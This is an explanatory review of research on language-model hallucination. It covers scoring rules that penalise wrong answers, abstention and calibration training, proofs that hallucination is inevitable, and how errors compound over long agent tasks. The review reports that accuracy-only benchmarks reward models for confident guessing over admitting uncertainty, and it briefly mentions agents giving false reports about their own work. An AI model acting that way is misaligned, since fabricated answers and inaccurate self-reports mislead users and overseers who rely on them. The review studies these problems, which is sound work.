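Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests, including SWE-bench for programming and Humanity's Last Exam for expert knowledge, and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale, and its instructions could give "I don't know" a 3 or 4 but a fair reply that contains hallucinations a 5 or 6. Developers use such scores to choose data, methods and the final version of a model, so the scores can affect how readily a model guesses even if no one trains it on the tests.

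The proposed remedy is to charge for mistakes and to state the price in the question. Pick a confidence threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right can then expect

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when $p$ is above $t$, so answering pays only above the threshold.

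| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score when 60% sure | Expected score when 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | -0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | -3.00 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty at $t = 0.75$ as 2.) The row with $t = 0$ is ordinary accuracy. The AA-Omniscience Index deducts one point for a wrong answer, so its threshold is 0.5. Its designers also mention a half-point penalty, which would lower the threshold to one third.

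No fixed threshold below 1 completely eliminates hallucinations, although Vempala presented this kind of scoring as a way to do so in a talk about OpenAI's paper. At $t = 0.9$, a model that follows the rule perfectly should still answer when it is 91% sure, and it will be wrong on 9% of those answers. The permitted error rate approaches zero only as $t$ approaches 1, when the model must abstain on everything it doesn't know for certain.

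### What happens when the scoring changes

OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison of o4-mini with the smaller GPT-5 model shows how much an accuracy score can leave out. Kalai and colleagues later reran both models on the test's 4,326 questions, first giving them only the question and then also telling them that only right answers counted, so they should make their best guess.

| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
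|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | OpenAI, 2025 | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Smaller GPT-5 | OpenAI, 2025 | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | Rerun, bare question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Smaller GPT-5 | Rerun, bare question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Rerun, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| Smaller GPT-5 | Rerun, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

o4-mini appears more accurate when the models are given only the question, but the GPT-5 model is slightly ahead when both are told to guess. The GPT-5 model had also abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. When it was told to guess, its abstention rate fell by about 62 percentage points. Its share of correct answers rose by only about 6 points, while its share of wrong answers rose by about 56. It was therefore right on roughly 9% of the questions it had been skipping, compared with 43% of those it had originally answered.

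The *Nature* version also tested a simple way to reduce errors in four stronger models. Each model answered a question twice, then judged whether the two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. The wrong-answer rates below are each model's accuracy minus its score with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
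|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% to 61% | ~28% to ~9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% to 42% | ~44% to ~14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% to 36% | ~47% to ~15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% to 34% | ~30% to ~20% |

A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject this method for all four models, even though it removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers in three of them. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, the method improved every score.

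When the questions stated how answers would be scored, the method improved scores at every penalty, including zero. At zero, though, the researchers changed the method so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. The gain there shows only that a second attempt helps accuracy slightly, and abstaining would still lower the score on a test of accuracy.

The results at higher penalties are more worrying. When the question stated a penalty of three or nine points per mistake, all four models scored below zero without the second check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

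### How much do the tests explain?

In *"Why language models hallucinate"— according to OpenAI*, Abbott responded "I don't buy it" to the company's summary of the 2025 paper, including its birthday example. The mathematics is probably the paper's best-supported part. Kalai and colleagues report that a follow-up by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the predicted relation between hallucination, singletons and calibration.

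The explanation for why errors survive post-training is easier to doubt. Developers all face the same accuracy leaderboards, yet hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience range from 4% for one recent Gemini model to 94% for a small open model. OpenAI itself released a model that abstained on half of the SimpleQA questions and scored slightly below its predecessor on accuracy. Leaderboards therefore can't fully explain the errors, and a developer who wants a more cautious model can evidently build one. The experiment with four models shows what a developer would lose on a leaderboard by adopting a particular fix, but it provides no evidence that any developer rejected one for that reason.

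Kalai and colleagues also concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could learn to abstain when a test announces a penalty for wrong answers but keep guessing in ordinary conversation. Tests that don't state their scoring rules are closer to everyday use in this respect. The three categories of right, wrong and abstained leave no room for a hedge such as "probably 1912, but check", which is often the most useful reply.

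### Training models to abstain or state their confidence

Experiments that change the reward in training give more direct evidence for the role of incentives. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and compared two rewards. Both gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, but the first also gave −1 for abstaining, while the second gave 0.

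In this form of reinforcement learning, the model answers each question several times, and training favours the answers whose reward is above the group's average. If one attempt is an abstention and another is a wrong answer, both get −1 under the two-way reward, so training doesn't favour one over the other. The abstention scores higher under the three-way reward. But if the other attempts are right, the abstention falls below the average and becomes less likely. The model therefore learns to abstain mainly on questions it keeps getting wrong.

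The table gives averages over four sets of questions, with and without retrieved documents. "Withheld" is the remainder after right and wrong answers.

| Model and setting | Reward | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, closed-book | Two-way | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Llama, closed-book | Three-way | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama, with documents | Two-way | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
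| Llama, with documents | Three-way | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen, closed-book | Two-way | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen, closed-book | Three-way | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen, with documents | Two-way | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen, with documents | Three-way | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

Training with the two-way reward almost eliminated abstention, as the incentive argument predicts. It also made closed-book errors more common, with Llama's error rate rising from 53.1% to 63.3%.

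The three-way reward removed between 3.4 and 7.5 wrong answers for each right answer it lost. That trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 0.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. But the model also withholds more answers, especially on hard questions. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, Qwen without documents went from 84.8% wrong to 5.3%, but its right answers fell from 13.2% to 3.6% and it declined nine questions in ten.

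The method used to teach abstention also affects how many questions a model gets right. An older approach samples 256 answers to each training question and, if none is right, teaches the model to reply "I don't know". Closed-book Qwen trained this way got 11.3% of questions wrong and 9.8% right. Reinforcement learning with the three-way reward led to about as many wrong answers but almost twice as many right ones.

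A model can also answer every question and say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer together with a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and used the reward

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, while the same answer with 10% confidence earns −0.01. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when $q = p$, and it then equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly.

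Some penalties for bad confidence lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer at 50% confidence has an expected reward of about −0.19. The model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0%, which earns 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B to answer questions from supplied paragraphs, sometimes after removing the relevant ones. With a plain accuracy reward, the model got 63.0% right and had a calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, of 0.37. A model that claimed near-certainty every time would have the same error. The new reward cut the error to 0.03, with 62.1% right. On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.46 with the accuracy reward and 0.21 with the new one. Stated confidence was therefore still well off on unfamiliar material, though better than before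 this training, when the error was 0.40.

This method leaves it to the user, or a program acting for the user, to decide which answers to discard, and how many are discarded depends on the confidence threshold. It doesn't help readers who ignore the confidence figure. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration score.

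(Calibration means something different in the theorems above. There it concerns how often a model produces a text compared with how often such texts occur. A model that always says "I don't know" about missing birthdays is badly calibrated in that sense, because people who write about birthdays usually give dates, but it is perfectly honest about its confidence.)

Both experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, so the size of the trade-off between right and wrong answers may be different in larger models. Its direction is probably the same, since the smaller GPT-5 model behaves in much the same way.

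### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

The titles of two earlier papers suggest that no amount of such training could be enough. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave the first version of the singleton result. It assumes that training documents are error-free and contain at most one arbitrary fact each, that the model generates text without a prompt, and that unseen claims are on average equally likely to be true. An arbitrary fact might be that a certain person ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. If half of the posts stating such facts contain one that appears nowhere else in the training data, a calibrated model should make up about half of the claims of this kind that it writes.

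Their model of language did not include abstention, which the 2025 paper added. But they wrote that their result does not mean that hallucination is inevitable, because post-training can reduce it at the expense of calibration. They also thought outside tools could help, such as a database of facts that the language model consults as it writes. They found no clear statistical argument that errors must occur in grounded work, such as summarizing a source, because if a program can check summaries against the source, it can filter out those that fail.

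*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves a much more general result under very different assumptions. It treats a language model as any computable function from input text to output text, and the truth as a function $f$ that gives exactly one correct output for each input. In the paper, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it differs from $f$ on at least one input.

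The proof uses diagonalisation, Georg Cantor's technique for showing that some infinities are larger than others. It lists every model at every stage of training as $h_0, h_1, h_2, \ldots$ and every possible input as $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$. It then defines the correct answer to $s_0$ to differ from $h_0$'s answer, the correct answer to $s_1$ to differ from $h_1$'s, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong on at least one input. A small extension of the argument makes every model wrong on infinitely many inputs.

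This proof is valid, but its standard is demanding. It defines the truth as a function built to contradict the models on the list, and a model must match that function on every possible input. Since each input has only one correct output, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it happens to be that output. OpenAI describes a simple program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". The program never states a falsehood, yet it would hallucinate by Xu and colleagues' definition. The two papers don't really contradict each other, because they define "hallucination" differently. OpenAI's definition is the relevant one for readers who care about false statements presented as fact.

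The theorem also applies to a model that uses tools, because a model combined with a fixed database and a search program is still a computable function. Only something outside the computation, such as a person who knows the answer, would formally escape the proof. Cossio's survey, *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), takes the theorem to mean that a model can't eliminate its errors by internal means such as step-by-step reasoning, and therefore needs outside aids like retrieval and human review. But retrieval alone wouldn't escape the proof. This matters little in practice, because the theorem doesn't establish how common the errors are. A model that was wrong on every billionth question would be wrong infinitely often, but hardly anyone would notice. The reply by Suzuki and colleagues, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*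 (2025), makes this point in its title.

### A limit on capability, or a price for caution?

None of these proofs limits what models can do in general. The statistical results limit how well a model can answer from memory when it never learned the fact, and a better reasoner or a human expert would face the same limit. Closed-book accuracy can't reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. The overall error rate can still be zero, because a model can always decline to answer, so the results describe a tradeoff between answering and abstaining.

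This makes the theorems nearly useless for predicting whether progress will slow. They were true both in November 2025, when the best AA-Omniscience score was 4.8, and in September 2026, when it was 44. Something that stays constant can't explain a change in pace, so even if hallucination is mathematically inevitable, it doesn't follow that AI is reaching a plateau.

Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often they give wrong answers. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon both answer a little under 60% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly, but GPT-5.5 gets about 37% wrong and Carbon about 5%. If a correct answer earned one point and a mistake lost three, GPT-5.5 would score about −54 per 100 questions and Carbon about 45. Even with a penalty of nine points per mistake, Carbon would score around 17. The two models answered different versions of the question set, so the exact gap means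 little, but it is far too large to be plausibly explained by the different questions. A forecaster would learn more from tracking scores at several penalties than from tracking accuracy or the hallucination rate alone.

These terms may not improve as models learn more. In OpenAI's example, a small model that has learned no Māori can easily answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model that has learned some has to judge whether it has learned enough to answer. Search lets a model answer more questions, but when it finds nothing, the model still has to decide whether to guess.

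Abstaining to avoid errors also causes far more trouble in some kinds of work than in others. A person who asks a chatbot for the date of an event loses little when it declines, since they can look the date up. An agent forty steps into a job can't skip the next one, so if it abstains, the job stops until someone helps.

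## Do errors add up over long tasks?

An agent that can't skip a step gets more chances to fail as the job gets longer. In a March 2023 debate, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called language models of the current kind "doomed" for this reason: they write one piece of text after another, and any piece can go wrong. If each step fails with probability $e$ and any failure ruins the whole, the chance of getting through $n$ steps is

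$$P(\text{success}) = (1-e)^n$$

A model that gets 99% of steps right would finish a 100-step task 37% of the time. With 99.9% of steps right, it would finish 90% of the time. To find how long a task the model can complete at a success rate $s$, set $(1-e)^n = s$ and take logarithms:

$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1-e)}$$

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
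|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 | 45 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

LeCun's formula also supports a more optimistic conclusion than the one he drew. For small $e$, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time is roughly $0.69/e$, so halving the error rate doubles that length. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% halves the error rate, but the gain would hardly show on a test of single steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

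### Errors that cluster, and errors that get fixed

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that every error is fatal and that nothing corrects them. Real tasks usually violate all three assumptions, often in ways that help the agent.

Suppose a model makes no errors on nine jobs in ten and gets a tenth of the steps wrong on the remaining one. Its average accuracy per step is still 99%, but it finishes about 90% of its 100-step jobs because the errors are concentrated in the jobs it fails. If each step independently had a 1% chance of error, it would finish only about 37%.

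The other two assumptions are easy to relax. Let $f$ be the share of errors that would ruin the task if they stood, and $r$ the share of those that the agent catches in time. The rate that belongs in the formula is then

$$e' = e \cdot f \cdot (1-r)$$

If $e$ is 1% and every uncaught error is fatal, catching nine in ten errors lowers $e'$ to 0.1%. The model still gets 99% of steps right at the first attempt, but it finishes 90% of 100-step tasks, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693.

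Whether an agent can catch nine errors in ten depends a lot on the feedback it gets. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, read transcripts of failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Newer models were much better than an early GPT-4 at adapting to a mistake instead of repeating a failed action. They still struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out relevant information. A programming agent sees at once that a test has failed, but an agent writing a report gets no such signal when it gets a date wrong.

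### Losing track of a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant, using a task that required almost no knowledge. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from -99 to 99. Each turn named one word, and the model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total. Since the prompt contained both the list and the next step, neither missing facts nor bad planning could explain a failure.

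The experiment used seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, instructed to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If it had been right 99% of the time on every turn, about half of its runs would have reached turn 69 without a mistake. Half of runs failing by turn 15 corresponds to about 95% accuracy per turn. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

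To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. Even with a fully correct history, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests they had trouble with long inputs. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 nearly overcame that problem. But without reasoning, models of every size did worse as the share of errors in the history rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, since a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue an error-filled text with more errors.

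Self-conditioning, in which one mistake makes another more likely, matters only when the agent could still have recovered from the first. If one wrong total already ruins the task, a higher chance of a second doesn't change the outcome.

Reasoning seems to remove the effect, at least in this task. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards success rather than plausible continuation, or because each turn started without the reasoning from earlier turns. Telling models to recheck their totals worked less well. Rechecking helped Gemma3 early on but used up its context window, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while doing it.

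A second experiment measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The last column applies the formula above to the results, so it assumes a constant error rate and no corrections.

| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
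| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

GPT-5 completed five times as many steps as Claude-4 Sonnet, with an implied accuracy per step only 0.04 percentage points higher. An ordinary test with a few thousand single steps could easily miss a difference that small.

It is less clear how much this tells us about real work. An agent with tools would use a program to do the sum, and real tasks usually allow more than one correct plan. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed annotated failures from three more realistic agent tests and judged that roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures in each test, respectively, resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that deciding which steps were correct in such tasks is subjective.

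### Do false statements lead to more false statements?

Hallucination usually means making false factual claims, not adding up numbers wrongly. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests factual claims in conversation. It has 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the model under test must cite sources for its claims. An automated judge opens those sources, including full PDFs, and checks up to five claims per reply.

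The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims whose source doesn't exist or doesn't support them or, for programming, the share of replies that contain an invented package, function or argument. Averaged over the four fields, GPT-5 scored 71.8% and GPT-5.2 58.8%, both without reasoning. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell from 60.0% to 30.2%, and that of GPT-5.2 with reasoning fell from 53.8% to 38.2%. Search mostly fixed the references themselves. On research questions with search on, only 7.0% of Opus 4.5's references failed, but 29.5% of its claims still went beyond what the source supported.

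In the three fields that required citations, the rate rose from one turn to the next. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes. They found that 3% to 20% of the wrong references from the first turn came back later, which is evidence of carry-over, though most did not come back. Another possible explanation is that later questions were harder because they asked for more detail. The experiment did not include conversations with altered histories, which could have separated the two explanations. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation because users typically moved from a broad request to a narrow fix.

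The absolute rates also need careful interpretation. A true statement with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination in this test, and half of the research questions were deliberately chosen to be about little-known papers. The judge agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, but that check covered only ten replies in one field. The conversations are only three turns long, and newer models have since replaced the strongest ones tested.

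*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), a single-author preprint from July, claims in its subtitle that hallucinations snowball faster in bigger models. Chakrabarti had 11 open models from three families write long factual answers with reasoning switched off, and used a Claude model with web search to check the claims. Bigger models made fewer false claims at the start of their answers, but their error rate rose more steeply, in relative terms, between the start and the end.

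The table shows four of the Qwen3 models on one set of questions. The last column combines the two before it and is approximate.

| Model size (parameters) | False claims at the start | Relative rise by the end | False claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 14% | ~72% |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 87% | ~49% |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 97% | ~42% |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 153% | ~28% |

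The biggest model has the steepest relative rise in errors but, despite what the paper's title suggests, is still by far the most accurate at the end.

Chakrabarti's other main measure has the same problem. It divides the chance of a false claim after a false one by the chance of a false claim after a true one. This ratio rose from 1.08 in the smallest model to 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model, even though both chances fell. The chance after a true claim fell from 74% to 29%, and the chance after a false one fell from about 80% to about 50%. The smallest model also had little room to show an effect, because the ratio can't exceed 1.35 when the chance after a true claim is 74%.

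The finding that false claims cluster looks sounder. It held even within answers that contained both true and false claims, which partly controls for the difficulty of the topic. Chakrabarti also used a stronger model to steer the weaker one away from words on which the two disagreed unusually strongly. This removed 35% to 74% of the later false claims, although a developer with access to the stronger model could use it instead. A common warning signal, based on how much a model's answers vary when it tries again, was about 30% weaker for follow-on errors than for the first one. An agent that relies on its own uncertainty to correct errors may therefore be worst at catching follow-on errors. Whether this applies to leading agents is unknown, because the study excludes reasoning, code and work from supplied sources.

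### Half-lives and time horizons

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people, not by the number of steps. It times people on a set of mostly software tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of success rate against human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at 15 minutes.

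Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a very simple model fits these data about as well as METR's own curve. It assumes a constant hazard, meaning that the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of steps. Success then halves every time the task gets longer by one 50% horizon, just as a radioactive sample decays, and the horizon at success rate $p$ is

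$$T_p = T_{50} \cdot \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

So the 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is 0.15 times as long, and the 99% horizon is 0.014 times as long. An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours could work for about four minutes at 99% reliability.

A constant hazard, meaning a chance of failure that stays the same throughout a task, would suggest that agents rarely recover from mistakes. Ord noticed that people in METR's data did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a success rate of about 0.4% on twelve-hour tasks, but they still succeeded over 20% of the time. People may be better than agents at repairing earlier errors, or the human curve may just mix people of different ability.

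Later agents don't fit the 0.32 ratio well. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported at least 16 hours and 3 hours 6 minutes, or a ratio of at most 0.19. (The two models faced different sets of tasks, so this is no evidence that the gap is narrowing.)

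A wide gap between the 50% and 80% horizons means that an agent completes many long tasks but still fails some short ones. For example, if an agent's hazard were constant within each task, with a half-life of 1 hour on half of the tasks and 100 hours on the other half, its 50% horizon would be 4.9 hours and its 80% horizon about 44 minutes, a ratio of 0.15. The gap would come from differences between tasks, and the time a task takes humans would be a poor guide to how hard it is for the agent.

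The gap could also mean that the hazard falls as a task goes on, perhaps because agents that choose a good approach early tend to stay on track. Ord adopted this view in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped his earlier assumption of a constant hazard. A declining hazard makes high reliability look further away. One common model replaces $t$ with $t^k$, where $k$ is below 1, and estimates of $k$ for leading agents range from 0.6 to 0.9. At $k = 0.6$, the 99% horizon is less than a thousandth of the 50% horizon, so the agent with a 50% horizon of five hours would have a 99% horizon of about 15 seconds.

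But METR's curves can't show which explanation is right. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves of this kind are always compatible with a hazard that rises within each task, if tasks differ enough. Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. If an agent solves half of the tasks of a given length, it may have an even chance on each one, and two attempts at the same task would then both succeed a quarter of the time. But if it always solves the same half and never the rest, both attempts would succeed half the time.

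METR's data are somewhere in between. According to an analysis that Zhao cites, an agent's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the attempts were independent, that would happen in about 60% of cases. Many failures therefore come from something in the task that the agent can't do, rather than from a random slip that a second attempt would avoid.

Zhao's estimates are evidence against a declining hazard for the five leading models in METR's older data. In the newer data, this result disappears when the analysis includes only tasks with directly measured human times. The method also assumes that a long task is like a short one that lasts longer, which these data can't confirm. AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding for this single-author preprint, so it is too early to conclude that hazards rise. It is safer to conclude only that nobody has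 yet shown that they fall.

The longest horizons are the least certain. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Few of those tasks are that long, so the 50% point depends on a handful of results and on the shape of the fitted curve. Horizons at very high success rates are hard to measure at any length, and METR could not confidently measure them at 95% in its 2025 study. Nobody has directly measured the 99% horizons above, and they change by more than a factor of ten with the choice of model.

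### Does reliability lag capability?

Anyone delegating a job to an agent needs to know whether it will succeed repeatedly, which average scores don't show. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tests included 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing and work with files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted each task five times. Further runs used reworded instructions, different data formats or tools that failed.

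Over 24 months of releases, the models' combined reliability score improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, and recent models broke fewer rules. But agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt, and on GAIA their stated confidence was no better than before at separating successes from failures. Many were also still sensitive to the wording of the request.

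These scores deliberately exclude accuracy, so the headline result is easy to misread. If an agent solves a task in a share $p$ of its attempts, its consistency score is $(2p-1)^2$. An agent that never solves the task scores a perfect 1. If its successor solves the task four times in five, consistency drops to 0.36, although almost anyone would prefer the successor. The slow rise in reliability is therefore compatible with a large rise in the number of tasks that agents complete every time. But it does show that better average performance hasn't made the remaining failures much easier to anticipate, which matters a great deal if no one reviews the work.

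The evidence is also fairly narrow. It includes only 26 customer-service tasks, and each test used only one scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions. A scaffold that reran failed steps or checked results might have changed the findings.

### How much of a short horizon is hallucination?

An agent can fail at a project in several ways, and time horizons don't distinguish between them. Suppose an agent has to move a company's customer records to a new system. It might rely on a software function that doesn't exist, which is a factual error. It might delete the old records before copying them, which is a planning error. Or it might garble one of 10,000 records while copying them, which is an execution error.

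A short horizon alone is therefore not evidence that hallucination is the cause. In the running-total experiment, models had every fact they needed and still failed within 15 turns. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of precise calculation. In METR's data, agents fail some tasks on every attempt. Missing knowledge could explain some of these failures, but so could a missing skill.

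The formula gives a rough estimate of how much removing factual errors would help. An agent that makes a fatal, uncorrected error on 1% of steps has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. If a fifth of those errors are factual, removing all the factual ones extends that length to 86 steps. If half are factual, it doubles to 138, and if nine in ten are, it reaches 693. Factual errors would be a minor bottleneck in the first case and a serious one in the last.

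The most direct way to measure the share of long-task failures caused by factual errors would be to give agents the same tasks with and without a verified source for every fact they need, and compare how far they get. Researchers should count an agent's false reports about its own work separately, because those reports mostly hide errors that something else caused.

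## Does persistent hallucination show that AI progress is slowing?

Nobody has measured how many failed long tasks are due to factual errors, but some critics think the survival of these errors is revealing anyway. Laid out in steps, their argument is:

1. Error rates have not fallen enough, although developers have used far more computing power and data.
2. Factual reliability is necessary for general capability, or is at least a fair gauge of it.
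3. Therefore general progress is slowing.

The second step contains two claims. One is that reliability is necessary, so a technology that can't achieve it has a ceiling, though it could still be approaching that ceiling quickly. The other is that reliability tracks overall progress, so stalled error rates are evidence that everything else has stalled too. Only the latter claim supports a conclusion about pace. It is also easier to test, because if it is true, error rates and general capability should have moved together.

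### The critics' case

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of language models, has for years linked hallucination to a wider slowdown in AI progress. In 2023, LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman offered to bet him any amount that hallucinations would be gone in three months. Marcus proposed $100,000 and Hoffman declined, according to The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025). Language models still hallucinated three months later, so Marcus would have won the bet.

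In *CONFIRMED*, Marcus wrote that language models had reached a point of diminishing returns, as he had already argued in April 2024. He also wrote that there is "no principled solution to hallucinations" in systems that work only with the statistics of language. His wording was a little more cautious by January 2026, when he wrote in *Let’s be honest, Generative AI isn’t going all that well* that models still can't be trusted and that scaling "probably won't cure these problems". He also cited the Remote Labor Index's finding that AI could do only about 2.5% of jobs.

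The argument is most persuasive if hallucination and other failures have a common cause. Suppose a model learns which words tend to follow others but has no separate record of what is true. That defect could lead it to invent a birthday, draw a faulty inference or make a bad plan. More data would make all of these failures rarer without eliminating any of them, and hallucination would be the easiest to notice. The rate of factual errors would then be a reasonable measure of overall progress.

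A commentary in Fortune (2025) extended the argument to reasoning models. It described a model that confidently reported a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Montana that never happened. The commentary accepted that extra reasoning time would help "at least on some kinds of problems", but predicted it would probably not be enough.

LeCun's formula for compounding errors leads to the conclusion that language models have a ceiling. In September 2026, the French magazine Alliancy reported his view that they are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (*For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*). He could be right even if the models keep improving quickly for several more years.

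Some arguments for a slowdown don't depend on hallucination, so lower error rates wouldn't refute them. Newport argues in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* that after GPT-4, AI companies got less and less from making models bigger and turned to post-training, which improves models on narrower sets of tasks.

Others share Marcus and LeCun's doubts about a quick fix for factual errors. AAAI (2025), the main scientific society for AI research, surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field. Around 60% of those who answered the questions on this theme disagreed that factuality or trustworthiness would soon be solved. When asked how to improve factuality, 73% rated research on new neural network architectures as important or very important, and 70% said the same of external fact-checking tools. These figures support the claim that the problem is hard. But respondents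 chose which themes to answer, and AAAI does not report how many answered this one. It also did not ask whether persistent errors meant slower progress in general.

### Errors and capability over the same period

The first premise is weaker now than it was at the time of the AAAI survey. The best AA-Omniscience score has since risen from 4.8 to 44 on the same questions, and errors in answers with browsing have fallen too. Models still make too many errors for a lawyer or doctor to use their answers unchecked, so a critic can fairly say that the rates have not fallen enough. But that is a point about the current level of errors, and judging the pace of progress requires measurements from at least two dates.

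Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score was 142.7 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch's pages on the index and on GPT-6 Astra. The best score therefore rose at a rate of about 11 points a year over the first eight months and 16 points a year over the next thirteen. Two intervals are too few to establish an acceleration, but they show no sign of a slowdown. Epoch estimates the trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year, and OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report.

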